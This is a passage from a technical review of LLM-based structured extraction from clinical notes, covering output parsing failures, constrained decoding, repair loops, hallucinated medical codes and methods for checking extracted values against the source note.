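In the mildest failures, the model outputs an intact record but adds text around it. It may begin with "Here is the extracted data", explain its choices at the end, or wrap the record in a code fence, the lines of three backticks that mark computer code in chat software. The discharge-summary prompt in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* forbids all of these additions. If they appear anyway, a few lines of code can usually remove them.

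Errors inside the record are harder to fix. These three lines come from real model output:

```text
"blood_pressure": 128/68,
"dose": 300mg,
"hematocrit": 37.3 "platelets": 126 K,
```

Each line contains a value that needed quotation marks, like the 20/40 in the eye-clinic record, and the last line is also missing a comma between its two fields.

A model can also repeat the same phrase until it reaches its output limit, leaving the record incomplete. A long but correct record can hit the limit too. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned nine decoders to list entities of 113 types in Japanese case reports, where a test sentence contained about 35 annotated mentions on average. Raising the limit from 900 tokens to 2,600 or 4,096 increased F1 by 0.052 to 0.085. At the higher limit, eight of the nine decoders beat both BERT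 taggers, which don't have to write out a list.

When a list was cut off, their software kept the complete entities where possible and closed the brackets. The output then parses, but the entities the model never reached look like ordinary omissions. A team should therefore record whether each output stopped at the output limit, as well as whether it parsed.

### Seven small models and three formats

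The broken lines above come from Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago's *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025). They tested seven open-weight models, now old, on 105 de-identified hospital notes. (Their counts by note type add up to 107, which fits the published percentages better.) Each model had to answer in JSON, in XML (which puts every value between named tags) and in YAML (which relies on colons and indentation).

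The "open" prompt asked for all the data in the note, without listing fields. The "targeted" prompts asked for medications, symptoms or demographics, one at a time, and told the model to return an empty object if there were none. The team did not use constrained decoding and always took the most probable token. The prompts asked for a code fence and the software could read the output inside one, so fences did not count as failures. The table gives the percentage of outputs that parsed, first with the open prompt and then with the targeted ones.

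| Model | JSON | XML | YAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.8 / 94.4 | 41.1 / 81.6 | 29.9 / 75.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 83.2 / 99.4 | 43.0 / 94.7 | 52.3 / 83.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 95.3 / 97.2 | 39.3 / 94.4 | 29.0 / 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.8 / 97.8 | 54.2 / 96.9 | 23.4 / 92.2 |
| Mistral 8B | 81.3 / 96.0 | 57.9 / 89.1 | 47.7 / 80.4 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 100 / 100 | 61.7 / 98.4 | 44.9 / 97.8 |
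| Qwen3 14B | 98.1 / 99.4 | 43.0 / 97.2 | 47.7 / 97.5 |

JSON scored highest in every comparison. The prompt mattered more than the size of the model. Llama 3.1 8B went from 59.8% to 97.8% in JSON when the prompt gave it a specific thing to look for, whereas the 14-billion-parameter models averaged only about 9 points more than the smallest ones across all formats and prompts. Targeted answers are probably shorter, which gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake.

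The software could not find an object at all in 221 outputs, 218 of them because of endless repetition. The published rates imply about 1,400 failures in total, so most failed outputs contained an object with faulty syntax. Some of the YAML failures may not occur in a working hospital. The notes had placeholders with asterisks in place of names, and an asterisk has a special meaning in YAML.

One of the repeating outputs also had incorrect content. The model kept repeating a list of symptoms that it labeled as implied by the note. The list included shortness of breath, for which the model cited an oxygen saturation of 100%, a normal reading. Software that cut off the repetition and kept the rest would put an unsupported symptom in the table.

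Longer notes led to unreadable output more often, though the correlation was weak (−0.08). In Neveditsin and colleagues' regression, 800 extra words cut the odds of readable output by nearly half. Discharge summaries did better than nursing notes of the same length, perhaps because they follow a template. Physician notes, which often contain dense strings of laboratory values and units, did worse.

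A parseability rate on one task is also a poor guide to the rate on another. *Large language models are poor clinical administrators* tested models on counting and filtering entries in structured emergency-department data. Llama 3.1 8B, whose output was parseable 97.8% of the time with Neveditsin and colleagues' targeted prompts, made JSON errors in 84.0% to 99.6% of these tasks.

### Constrained decoding

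Constrained decoding prevents most syntax errors by blocking them as the model writes.

1. Before the model starts, software converts the schema into rules that determine which tokens may come next at any point in the record.
2. The model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
3. The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero, which is called masking, and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.
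4. The software picks a token, updates its position in the rules and returns to the second step.

For an allowed token, the third step amounts to

P(token after masking) = P(token) / Z

where Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens. If the first token has to be an opening curly bracket, the model cannot write a greeting or a code fence.

Masking can also hide an error that would otherwise stop the record from parsing. Suppose a note gives a blood pressure of 128/68, but the schema defines the field as a number. Once the model has written `"blood_pressure": 128`, the slash is forbidden, so the model may end the number there. The record then parses, but the 68 is missing. Defining the field as text avoids this.

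A missing value is even more dangerous. Suppose we prompt the model to write "not stated" if the note gives no acuity for the left eye, and that each continuation is one token. The probabilities in this example are illustrative, not measured.

| Continuation | No masking | Schema allows only an acuity | Schema allows an acuity or `null` | Schema allows an acuity or "not stated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
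| "not stated" | 70% | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| `null` | 6% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 20/30 | 14% | 58% | 47% | 15% |
| 20/40 | 10% | 42% | 33% | 11% |

Without masking, the model would usually give the right answer, since "not stated" has a probability of 0.7. A schema that allows only an acuity rules out both "not stated" and `null`, so the model has to output a made-up measurement. In the next column, the schema allows an empty value but gives it a different name from the one in the prompt, and the model still makes up an acuity 80% of the time. The prompt and the schema therefore need to use the same word for a missing value.

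Lists also need a valid empty value. The discharge-summary prompt in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* tells the model to put at least "other" in a list if the note is indeterminate. Someone who reads "other" cannot tell whether the patient had something unusual or the note was unclear.

Wiest, Ferber and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-preserving large language models for structured medical information retrieval*, used Llama 2 to look for five findings in 500 patient histories. Its JSON lacked brackets and contained characters that broke the parser, so they switched to grammar-based sampling, a form of constrained decoding, and made the model write an excerpt from the history followed by `true` or `false`.

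The grammar fixed the syntax, but the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, still reported ascites (fluid in the abdomen) in 23% of the histories of patients without it. The largest model did so in 5%. For another patient, the smallest model wrote "She had confusion present at admission", although the history did not mention confusion. The grammar did not force these errors, because it also allowed `false`.

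Constrained decoding does not always produce valid output in practice. *LEAF* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used it with three models to extract 35 symptoms from Chinese respiratory records. In a trial on 21 cases, some of Phi-4's answers still came in a code fence, which the team had to strip. Masking from the first token should make a fence impossible, so the constraint was probably not active throughout those answers. On the full data, between 96.0% and 100% of the outputs were valid JSON. Masking also cannot complete a record that is cut off at the output limit.

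Large schemas cause a different problem. The February paper *ExtractBench* repeated its 210 extractions with the providers' own structured-output settings. Each provider supports only part of the JSON Schema standard and rejected some of the schemas. Accuracy sometimes fell even with schemas that a provider accepted. With a 369-field schema for company filings, none of the outputs were valid. A hospital with hundreds of registry fields would do better to split them into smaller schemas.

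### Whether a strict format makes answers worse

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that requiring a model to answer in a set format can make its answers less accurate. They gave five models, all now old, the same tasks under three conditions: in free text, with a request for a format, and in JSON mode, where the provider's software restricts the output to JSON. Scores on maths problems and puzzles generally fell as the restrictions tightened. In a puzzle that involved joining the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning could not help.

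On classification tasks, however, JSON mode was competitive with free text and sometimes better. It markedly improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's performance at choosing one of 49 diagnoses. Tam and colleagues suggest that a short list of permitted answers prevents mistakes. Many extraction fields, such as which eye a finding concerns, are more like classification than like a maths problem.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt blamed the prompts for the losses. One JSON-mode prompt told the model to use "the tool" without describing any tool, mentioning JSON or naming the fields. When Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with fuller prompts, enforced structure did slightly better on all of them, for example 77% against 73% on the letter puzzle. Kurt tested only one model and works for .txt, which develops structured-generation software, but the criticism of the prompt is fair.

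Later researchers separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it, and got conflicting results. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open-weight models on maths, science and logic. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it through masking lowered it by another 1.6. Three recent commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that, on 200 school maths problems, asking for JSON had little effect, but enforcing a grammar lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. Training may also matter. Schall and de Melo, in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, found that constraints often helped base models but frequently hurt instruction-tuned ones on generation tasks.

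Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) offer a proof in *Constrained Decoding* that masking by itself cannot lower the probability of the correct answer. If the prompt and the reasoning stay the same, masking divides the probability of each token in that answer by Z, the total probability of the tokens allowed at that step, which is never more than 1. In the acuity example, "not stated" rises from 70% to 74% under the schema that allows it.

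The proof holds only if the format permits the correct answer, which the acuity-only schema does not. It also assumes that the reasoning is fixed in advance, so it does not rule out a loss when a grammar changes how the model reasons. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the most consistent gains came from excluding impossible answers, such as anything other than four letters in the name puzzle.

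Nearly all of this evidence comes from maths and puzzles, but Han and colleagues tested clinical extraction directly. Enforcing a schema changed F1 by between −0.014 and +0.008 in seven models that they had not fine-tuned. The best F1 of any model without fine-tuning was only 0.337, so extraction remained poor even when the JSON was valid. Two further models wrote out their reasoning before the answer, and the schema restricted that reasoning too, so the team added a test that applied the schema only to the final answer.

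Current evidence suggests that when a team extracts stated values, a schema with no correct option is a bigger risk than the format itself. If a field requires reasoning, the model can reason in free text first and fill in the record in a second step. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), this recovered 80% of the accuracy that a Claude Haiku model had lost on hard maths problems and 87% of GPT-4o mini's loss. For an acuity that only needs copying, a second step probably has little benefit and gives the model another chance to change the number.

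### Repair and retry

Ordinary code should make mechanical repairs, such as removing a Markdown fence or a greeting, because it leaves the values unchanged. Adding missing quotation marks is riskier because the program has to decide where a value such as 128/68 ends, and a wrong guess could include the next field in that value.

If code cannot fix the output, the software can ask a model to try again. Tam and colleagues had Claude 3 Haiku reformat unreadable answers, which improved scores in JSON and YAML. Resending the same prompt is less promising because, if the software always takes the most probable token, it will normally get the same broken record back.

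Retries can also fail repeatedly on the same notes. *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs* describes a test on 70 admission notes. With a plain request for JSON, between 74.3% and 78.6% of Mistral 7B's outputs were valid on the first attempt, depending on the run. After a retry, 18.6% to 21.4% still failed, so the retry fixed only a few notes in each run.

A better method is to give the model a list of its errors. Shen (2026), in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, had three small models produce diagnoses, procedure codes and prescriptions for 320 written scenarios. A program checked every field and sent the model the specific violations, up to three times. Compliance with the schema rose from 89.0% to 99.0%, but the third attempt fixed no further errors. Most of the errors were in notation, such as "BD" instead of "BID"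 for twice a day, which a lookup table could have corrected.

Shen did not assess whether the repaired answers were clinically correct. One rule required `true` in both of the schema's safety fields, which covered an allergy check and a drug-interaction check. A model that answered `false` in either received an error message and had to try again. Applied to real notes, that rule would push a model to report an allergy check that nobody had documented.

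If a required field is empty because the note contains no value for it, a repair message about the missing value can lead the model to invent one. The message should repeat that an empty value is acceptable, and the prompt should include the note again so that the model does not work only from its own faulty record. Software can then compare the two versions and flag any change to a field that had no error.

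### Notes that drop out

Some outputs will remain unreadable. If 2% of 50,000 notes fail and are left out, the table will lack 1,000 notes. These are unlikely to be a random sample, because the notes that fail tend to be longer, and longer notes often belong to sicker patients.

Suppose that 5,000 of the 50,000 notes record a complication, and that 400 of the 1,000 lost notes are among them. The table then shows 4,600 complications in 49,000 notes, a rate of 9.4% instead of 10%. The rate is only slightly off, but 8% of the patients with a complication are missing from the table, which is serious if the purpose was to find them.

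Dropping notes can also distort a comparison of models. Luo and colleagues scored each of their three models only on the test records for which it had produced valid output. Phi-4 produced valid output for all 651 records, Qwen2.5 for 650, and BianCang, a model trained on Chinese medicine, for 625. If the 26 missing records were difficult, BianCang's score is too high.

*Open LLM-based actionable incidental finding extraction*, a study of PET-CT scan reports, used a stricter rule. After five failed attempts, the software entered a null answer and counted it as incorrect. This is fair for scoring a model, but a research table needs a separate code for "unreadable" so that nobody mistakes a failure for a correct abstention. The team can also use the code to find the notes that someone must read by hand, and to check whether those notes are longer or come from particular wards.

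### Invented and misused codes

A medical code can pass a format check and still not exist, because the check may test only the code's shape. Shen's checker, for instance, accepted any five-digit number as a procedure code. Looking codes up in the official list catches nonexistent ones, such as those that Born and colleagues' models made up, but not real codes used wrongly.

*Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* counted both errors. Researchers in Leipzig gave GPT-5 the reports of 100 operations on meningiomas, tumours of the membranes around the brain, and asked for the German procedure codes. They ran every report five times with different supporting material. They scored a report as correct only if the model coded the main procedure and all applicable extras, such as nerve monitoring.

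| Supporting material | Reports coded correctly | Hallucinated codes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 105 |
| Official catalogue, 662 pages | 44 | 51 |
| Phrases from 50 earlier reports, with their codes | 70 | 2 |
| Rules for coding meningioma surgery | 79 | 8 |
| All three | 86 | 6 |

The catalogue halved the number of hallucinated codes without making any more reports correct. It lists the codes that exist but gives little guidance on when to use them, which the rules and phrases supplied. (For the first two rows, the paper also gives 66 wrongly coded reports out of 100, which cannot be right if 44 were correct.)

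Across all five conditions, the study's averages imply 94 nonexistent codes and 78 real codes used wrongly. The nonexistent codes appeared in 6.2% of the outputs, about three in each, and the misused codes appeared in 13%, usually one in each. Looking up each code would therefore catch more than half of the hallucinated codes but miss the misused ones, which affected about twice as many outputs.

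A safer design has the model write less. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026), the model returns only an identifier and a value for each finding. Software then fills in the official name and data type from the schema, so the model cannot invent either, though it can still pick the wrong identifier.

Brens, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins*, combine several of these methods. FHIR is a standard for exchanging health records between computer systems, and it specifies which fields each kind of record must have and which code lists they may use. Their system works in three stages:

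1. A search tool finds up to ten candidate codes from each code list for every medical term in the note.
2. The model writes the FHIR record under a schema derived from the standard. The prompt tells it not to invent codes, and to keep the plain text and omit the code if no candidate fits.
3. The official FHIR validator checks the record and returns any errors to the model, for up to three repairs.

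The design is sensible, but the paper labels its main results as placeholders, so it provides no evidence of how well the system works. Brens and colleagues also describe calculating the validity rate without the records that still fail after three repair attempts, which would hide failures that the rate should count.

Letting the model omit the code should help when the right one is not among the candidates, which may be what went wrong in Born and colleagues' experiment with five candidates. However, the validator cannot correct a bad choice. In an example from Brens and colleagues, a model coded a note about type 2 diabetes as diabetes in general. The code exists and the record is valid, but a search for patients with type 2 diabetes could miss this patient.

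## Checking each value against the note

A record can parse, satisfy its schema and contain only real codes, yet report an acuity that nobody measured. A person or program can find such errors only by comparing each value with the note. The least demanding check is a text search, and the most demanding uses a second model to reread the whole note.

The table lists five entries a model might write for the eye-clinic note, with the supporting quotes the prompt asks for. Only the first entry is correct. The other columns show what each check would do if it worked as intended.

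| Entry and quote | Exact match | Fuzzy match | Entailment from the quote | Judge with the whole note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right eye 20/40, "visual acuity right eye 20/40" | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Right eye 20/30, "Visual acuity: right eye 20/30" | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Left eye 20/40, "Visual acuity: right eye 20/40" | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
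| Smoking present, "smoking" | Accepts | Accepts | May accept | Rejects |
| No drugs, no quote | Cannot check | Cannot check | Cannot check | Rejects, if told to look for omissions |

### Matching the quote

For an exact match, software searches the note for the quote, character by character. This catches invented quotes, needs no model and takes almost no time. But it also rejects the correct entry in the table, because the model dropped a capital letter and a colon.

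How often this happens depends on the model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 questions about heart and diabetes guidelines and support each claim with a verbatim quote. Claude Opus 5's quotes matched the source exactly 99.5% of the time, compared with 44.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Another 23.9% of Haiku's quotes matched once the software ignored capital letters, minor symbols and formatting, which is called a normalised match. Normalisation should keep punctuation inside numbers, because deleting a decimal point turns 2.5 mg into 25 mg.

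A fuzzy match tolerates small differences of any kind. *EviGen* (2026), a system that writes clinical rationales with quotes from the notes, slides the quote along the note and scores the best-aligned stretch of text:

score = 100 × 2 × (characters shared in the same order) / (length of quote + length of stretch)

The software accepts a quote that scores 90 or more. By this formula, the correct quote with the missing colon scores 96.6, and the quote with 20/30 in place of 20/40 scores 96.7. Because the wrong quote scores higher, no threshold can reject it and still accept the correct one, so the software must also require every number to match exactly.

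Quotes with an ellipsis need their own rule. *EviGen* splits them at the ellipsis and uses the lowest score of any piece. But "68-year-old woman ... had macular degeneration" would still pass, even though the second piece refers to her mother in the note.

A quote can also match the note word for word without supporting the value. In the guideline study, 98.0% of Claude Opus 5's claims had at least one verbatim quote, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%. For example, one claim recommended aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, but its quote gave the dose and purpose without a starting date. The gap is probably smaller for extraction, because a single acuity value contains fewer details than a sentence of medical advice.

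### Entailment

An entailment check tests whether one text follows from another. The source can support a claim, contradict it, or do neither, which researchers call neutral. Lei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chain of Natural Language Inference for Reducing Large Language Model Ungrounded Hallucinations*, treat both contradicted and neutral claims as ungrounded, which suits extraction.

To check a record this way, software turns each entry into a sentence, such as "The acuity of the patient's left eye is 20/40". The quote about the right eye neither supports nor contradicts that sentence, so the entry fails. "The patient smokes" fails because "Denies smoking" contradicts it.

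Lei and colleagues found that models sometimes overlook details in a long sentence, so they added a second check. Software picked out the names, numbers and other entities in each sentence that had passed the first check, and the model judged them one at a time. If an entry said that the woman takes 500 mg of AREDS vitamins for dry macular degeneration, the second check would examine the invented dose separately. The method needs one model call per entry and another for each detail, though the calls can be short. The team tested it with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, on general text such as news summaries.

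The result of the check depends on how much of the note the checking model sees. If it sees only the word "smoking", it may accept that the patient smokes. Seeing too little can also make it reject correct entries. In the guideline study, the judge saw only the quotes, and it found 401 of the 645 Claude Opus 5 claims it assessed less than fully supported. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search the guideline sections Opus had read, that model found full support for 316 of the 401.

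A reasonable compromise is to supply the full sentence containing the quote, the neighbouring sentences and the section heading. The software should copy this text from the note, not from the model's output. Otherwise a misquoted "right eye 20/30" will appear to confirm an acuity of 20/30.

### VERGE

A judge model that reads the whole note can detect that "smoking" follows "Denies" and find the vitamins missing from the extracted record. This takes more compute because the model may have to process the full note again for every value. The judge can also misread the note.

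Hooman, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *VERGE*, combined quote matching with such a judge. They wanted to find six possible warning signs of bowel cancer, such as rectal bleeding and weight loss, and any family history of the disease. Their 578 notes came from 326 adults under 50 at Parkland Health in Dallas. A clinician labelled each finding in each note, which gave 4,033 note–finding pairs, 702 of them positive. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, did all the language-model work:

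1. The model answers yes or no for all seven findings at once and quotes evidence from the note. Its prompt also contains medical synonyms and passages from research papers.
2. A second step puts each answer into a standard form. It has no access to the note, so it cannot add evidence.
3. Software compares each quote with the note, using exact, normalised and looser matches, and grades the result as strong, moderate, weak or none.
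4. The model, now acting as a judge, reads the full note. It checks whether the finding is present and current, whether it belongs to the patient, and whether the quote directly supports it.
5. For each "no", the system searches the note for the finding and its synonyms, in case the first answer missed it.
6. If a claim fails, the model receives a list of the problems and proposes a correction. A corrected "yes" without a matching quote becomes a "no".
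7. If the answer has changed, it goes through the checks again. After five rounds, the system sends any unresolved claim to a person.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based software | 0.846 | 0.613 | 0.711 |
| Llama's first answer | 0.764 | 0.705 | 0.733 |
| VERGE | 0.849 | 0.702 | 0.769 |

These figures imply that false positives fell from about 153 to 88, while the number of true positives hardly changed. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in precision was 0.057 to 0.112. Most of the improvement came from two findings, rectal pain and rectal bleeding. F1 fell slightly for diarrhoea, constipation and weight loss.

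The checks flagged 367 claims, some for more than one reason. Only 8 had a quote with no real match in the note, and another 46 had a weak match, but 222 failed the judge's test of clinical validity. In one of these, the model reported abdominal pain but quoted a real passage about bright red blood after a hard bowel movement. Misattributed evidence was therefore far more common than fabricated evidence, and quote matching alone would have missed most of it. Some of the judge's 222 verdicts are probably wrong, but even if only half are right, they outnumber the 8 quotes with no real match by more than ten to one.

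VERGE sent 61 claims (1.5%) to a person, 59 of them because they were still unresolved after five rounds. The corrections changed 98 labels from wrong to right and 35 from right to wrong. That makes 133 changes, but Hooman and colleagues list only 80 claims as resolved with a new label. A claim whose label flips in each of five rounds ends with the opposite label, so some of the measured gain probably comes from claims that VERGE also sent to a person.

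The study covers one health system, and a single clinician labelled the notes. Only 18 notes recorded a family history of bowel cancer, and VERGE found about three of them. It missed about 30% of the positives across all seven findings.

### Provenance gates

A provenance gate keeps a value out of the table unless it comes with acceptable evidence. The *CONTEXT-PCa* protocol, for example, gives values such as diabetes their own evidence field, checks the evidence against the source, and links every value to the document it came from.

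Andrew (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs*, used synthetic notes to test a gate that withholds poorly supported answers. Mistral Small 3.2 had to decide whether a diagnosis preceded, followed or overlapped with the start of treatment, and to quote its evidence. The gate withheld the answer if the quote was not in the note, was shorter than 10 characters or covered less than 3% of the note. It also withheld answers that changed too often when Andrew reworded the question. The system stored each withheld answer with the reason, so later users could distinguish it from a value that nobody had looked for.

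The gate released answers for 70.0% of the 1,000 ordinary notes, and 66.3% of those answers were right. A simple rule based on the order of events and the number of days mentioned was right for 65.1% of all the notes, so the model did not use the evidence especially well.

Andrew then tested whether the gate would withhold answers when evidence was missing. The test added a sentence to each of 579 notes saying that the information about timing was missing, and left the original text unchanged. The gate had released 58.9% of the answers for these notes before the change and released none afterward. Since the original text was still there, the model was responding to the added sentence, and the result does not show that the gate can detect missing evidence.

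The results were worse when an editing model removed the evidence without marking the removal. In 238 notes where the checks found no remaining clue, the gate released 27.7% of the answers, down from 75.6%. In 269 notes that retained a hint, it released 68.8%, and 38.4% of those were right. By comparison, always choosing the most common relation would have been right for 35.4% of the original notes. A second gate, based on BERT and trained to recognise missing evidence, released an answer for all 81 of its altered notes, and its accuracy fell from 93.8% to 59.3%.

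A team testing its own gate should therefore delete the acuity from a note without leaving a marker such as "[removed]". Even the 27.7% may be too favourable, because the same Mistral model edited the notes, checked the edits and was then tested on them.

The limits on quote length also don't transfer directly to other notes. A 10-character minimum would reject "20/40" but accept "Denies smoking". In a 5,000-character discharge summary, 3% is 150 characters, longer than most passages that state a single value.

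### Selecting text instead of writing it

To rule out invented quotes, software can number the lines of the note, have the model return only line numbers, and copy those lines from the note.

*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) compared selecting lines with copying out sentences, using hospital guidelines. For 96 questions about acute care, the lines gpt-oss-120b selected contained 94% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 83% for the sentences it copied. But only 54% of the words in the selected lines belonged to the reference answers, compared with 79% for the copied sentences. Clinicians found no major omissions in the selected lines, but judged 4.2% of the answers irrelevant and said 29% contained unnecessary material.

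Selecting shorter passages is more precise in principle, but choosing the right words is difficult. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) had models highlight the parts of research papers that answered a query. A small tagger with 150 million parameters had the best word-level F1, 53.6 out of 100, while the best large language model reached 48.7. The test had only 100 pairs of queries and passages, and the annotators found the choice of words subjective.

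A model could still select the line about the right eye to support an acuity for the left eye. Having the model select lines therefore replaces quote matching, but the entailment check and the judge are still needed. If the model also writes the value in a separate field, that value needs checking too.

### How reliable the verifiers are

A verifier can reject correct values and accept wrong ones. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, measured both errors. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory, and GPT-4.1 mini compared each claim with passages from European heart guidelines. The team ran this three times with each of four search methods, then reviewed all 606 claims the verifier refuted on its first pass.

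| What the refuted claim was | Number |
|---|---|
| A true hallucination | 284 (47%) |
| Correct, so the verifier was wrong | 235 (39%) |
| Correct according to another source | 50 (8%) |
| Based on a different edition of the guideline | 37 (6%) |

Fewer than half of the refutations were true hallucinations. The team then had GPT-5.4 judge the same 606 claims, plus 300 that the first verifier had accepted. The two verifiers agreed on 74.2% of them, with a moderate kappa of 0.505. GPT-5.4 repeated 113 of the first verifier's 235 mistakes, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that a value is wrong.

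The first verifier was inconsistent too. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the confirmed hallucinations, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. These percentages leave out any hallucination that no run flagged. To look for those, a doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts, and the team estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong. Of the 11 reviewed claims that GPT-5.4 had disputed, 3 were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89. Disagreement between verifiers is therefore useful for choosing which values a person should check.

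Automatic correction can add errors. The verifier was still flagging 49 real errors in the final answers, 17 of which the correction step had introduced. The system was still useful, since only 1.7% of final answers contained such an error. For extraction, it is safer to keep the original value and mark it as disputed than to let a model rewrite it without leaving a record.

Checking against a note may be easier than checking against a guideline, because the verifier can read the entire source without depending on a search. Narrow questions may also help. The judge in Zhang and colleagues' study only had to decide whether given quotes supported a given sentence, and its kappa with two of the researchers was 0.86 and 0.81 on 70 cases. But when few values are wrong, most of the alarms from even an accurate verifier can be false, as in the earlier calculation for judge models.

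### Signals from the model itself

Some checks use the extraction model's own behaviour to find doubtful values. The simplest is self-verification, in which the model reviews its answer. In an early example, *Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction* (2023), GPT-4 listed a patient's drugs with their status and then found the passage supporting each one. Adding this evidence step improved F1. VERGE also uses self-verification, since one Llama model both extracts and judges. Self-verification can miss errors because a model that misunderstands an abbreviation the first time will probably misunderstand it again.

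**Repeated sampling** means running the same extraction several times and distrusting values that change. Three runs take three times as much computation, which is part of the reason *Reverse Probing* (2026) rejects the method for long clinical documents. *Reverse Probing* instead feeds the finished text back into a model and estimates the uncertainty of each token from the model's internal activity.

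Consistent answers can also be wrong. In *Data extraction from free-text stroke CT reports using GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B*, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three runs for 97.6% of data points. But it misclassified the radiologist's certainty in 10% of cases, including 13 of the 20 findings that were "unlikely", "possible" or "likely". If those classifications were as stable as its other answers, repeated runs would have exposed few of the errors. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) explains that agreement between runs shows only how likely an answer is compared with the model's other answers, not how likely it is to be true. For example, a model that has learned to expect 20/30 may give that value in every run even when it is wrong.

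**Token probabilities** need only one run. A common measure is the margin:

margin = P(most probable token) − P(second most probable token)

In the earlier example with invented scores, the right eye's 20/40 had a margin of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. With the instruction to write `null` for a missing value, the left-eye field had a margin of 0.67 − 0.24 = 0.43, so a team might review it. If constrained decoding is on, the software should use the probabilities from before masking, because masking can make an invented value look more certain.

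When a term spans several tokens, the lowest margin is more informative than the average. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* gives the example of "Anticholinergic Toxicity", a wrong diagnosis that one model wrote in five tokens. The model was very uncertain about the first token, but the other four were almost inevitable after that.

*Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues, 2026) tested the margin on real reports of heart scans. Llama 3.3 70B extracted how narrow each coronary artery was on a six-step scale, and its answers differed from a radiologist's for 110 of 1,077 arteries. All but seven of the errors were off by one step.

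The team measured each signal by its AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen error looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct value. Guessing gives 0.5, and the margin alone gave only 0.580. A statistical model using the severity of the narrowing, the amount of calcium and the artery's name reached 0.805, and adding the margin raised this to 0.862. The margin is therefore more useful when combined with knowledge of which values are difficult. Reviewing only the half of the arteries with the lowest margins would have found 69 of the 110 errors, compared with about 55 in a random half.

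Asking the model how confident it is seems to work less well than using the margin, since self-reported confidence was less strongly linked to errors in the same study. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was at most 0.124, and Grok gave 69.2% of its answers the maximum confidence score of 10.

Hooman and colleagues tried to use uncertainty to find missed symptoms. They calculated the entropy of each yes/no decision, where *p* is the probability of "yes":

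entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is highest when *p* is 0.5. Of the 571 negative answers flagged for high entropy, 53 (9.3%) were wrong, compared with about 6% of all negative answers, so flagging was only slightly better than choosing at random. A further review of the flagged answers recovered 5 missed findings but added 35 false positives, which lowered precision from 0.849 to 0.802. The notes behind the flagged answers were often ambiguous, so high entropy may help decide what a person should read, but it is a poor reason to change an answer automatically.

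### Verifying a relation

A relation can be wrong even if both of its entities are in the note. Laufer, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026), in *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions*, measured this on synthetic clinic notes with instructions such as "MRI brain in two weeks". A fine-tuned Llama 3 8B found the tests and appointments with an F1 of 0.992, but F1 fell to between 0.51 and 0.57 when an answer also needed the right date to count. GPT-4o mini's F1 fell similarly, from 0.963 to 0.53.

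Some of these errors came from linking a test to the wrong time and others from calculating the date incorrectly. Laufer and colleagues avoided the second problem by using a BERT-based model to label and link the phrases, then ordinary code to calculate the dates. Their system reached an F1 of 0.986 even for types of test that weren't in the training notes. The notes were synthetic, and real notes are less regular, so the scores would probably be lower in a hospital.

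Dates also caused errors in real records. The audit of 600 notes in *Dementia-R1* found 11 errors. These included the three fabricated scores and scores that the model assigned to the wrong visit because one note contained results from several dates.

To verify a relation, the software should first locate each entity separately in the note. It should then write the relation as a sentence and check that sentence against a passage that connects the two entities. For the eye-clinic note, the sentence is "The patient takes AREDS vitamins for dry macular degeneration". The supporting passage must include "taking AREDS vitamins for it" and the earlier words that "it" refers to. A quote containing only "AREDS vitamins" would show that the vitamins appear in the note, but not why the patient takes them.

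The check should also cover how the entities are related. A team can test this by giving its verifier a true statement and a false version of it, such as "AREDS vitamins improve the patient's macular degeneration". If the verifier accepts both, it is probably checking only that the note mentions the entities.

### Verifying an empty field

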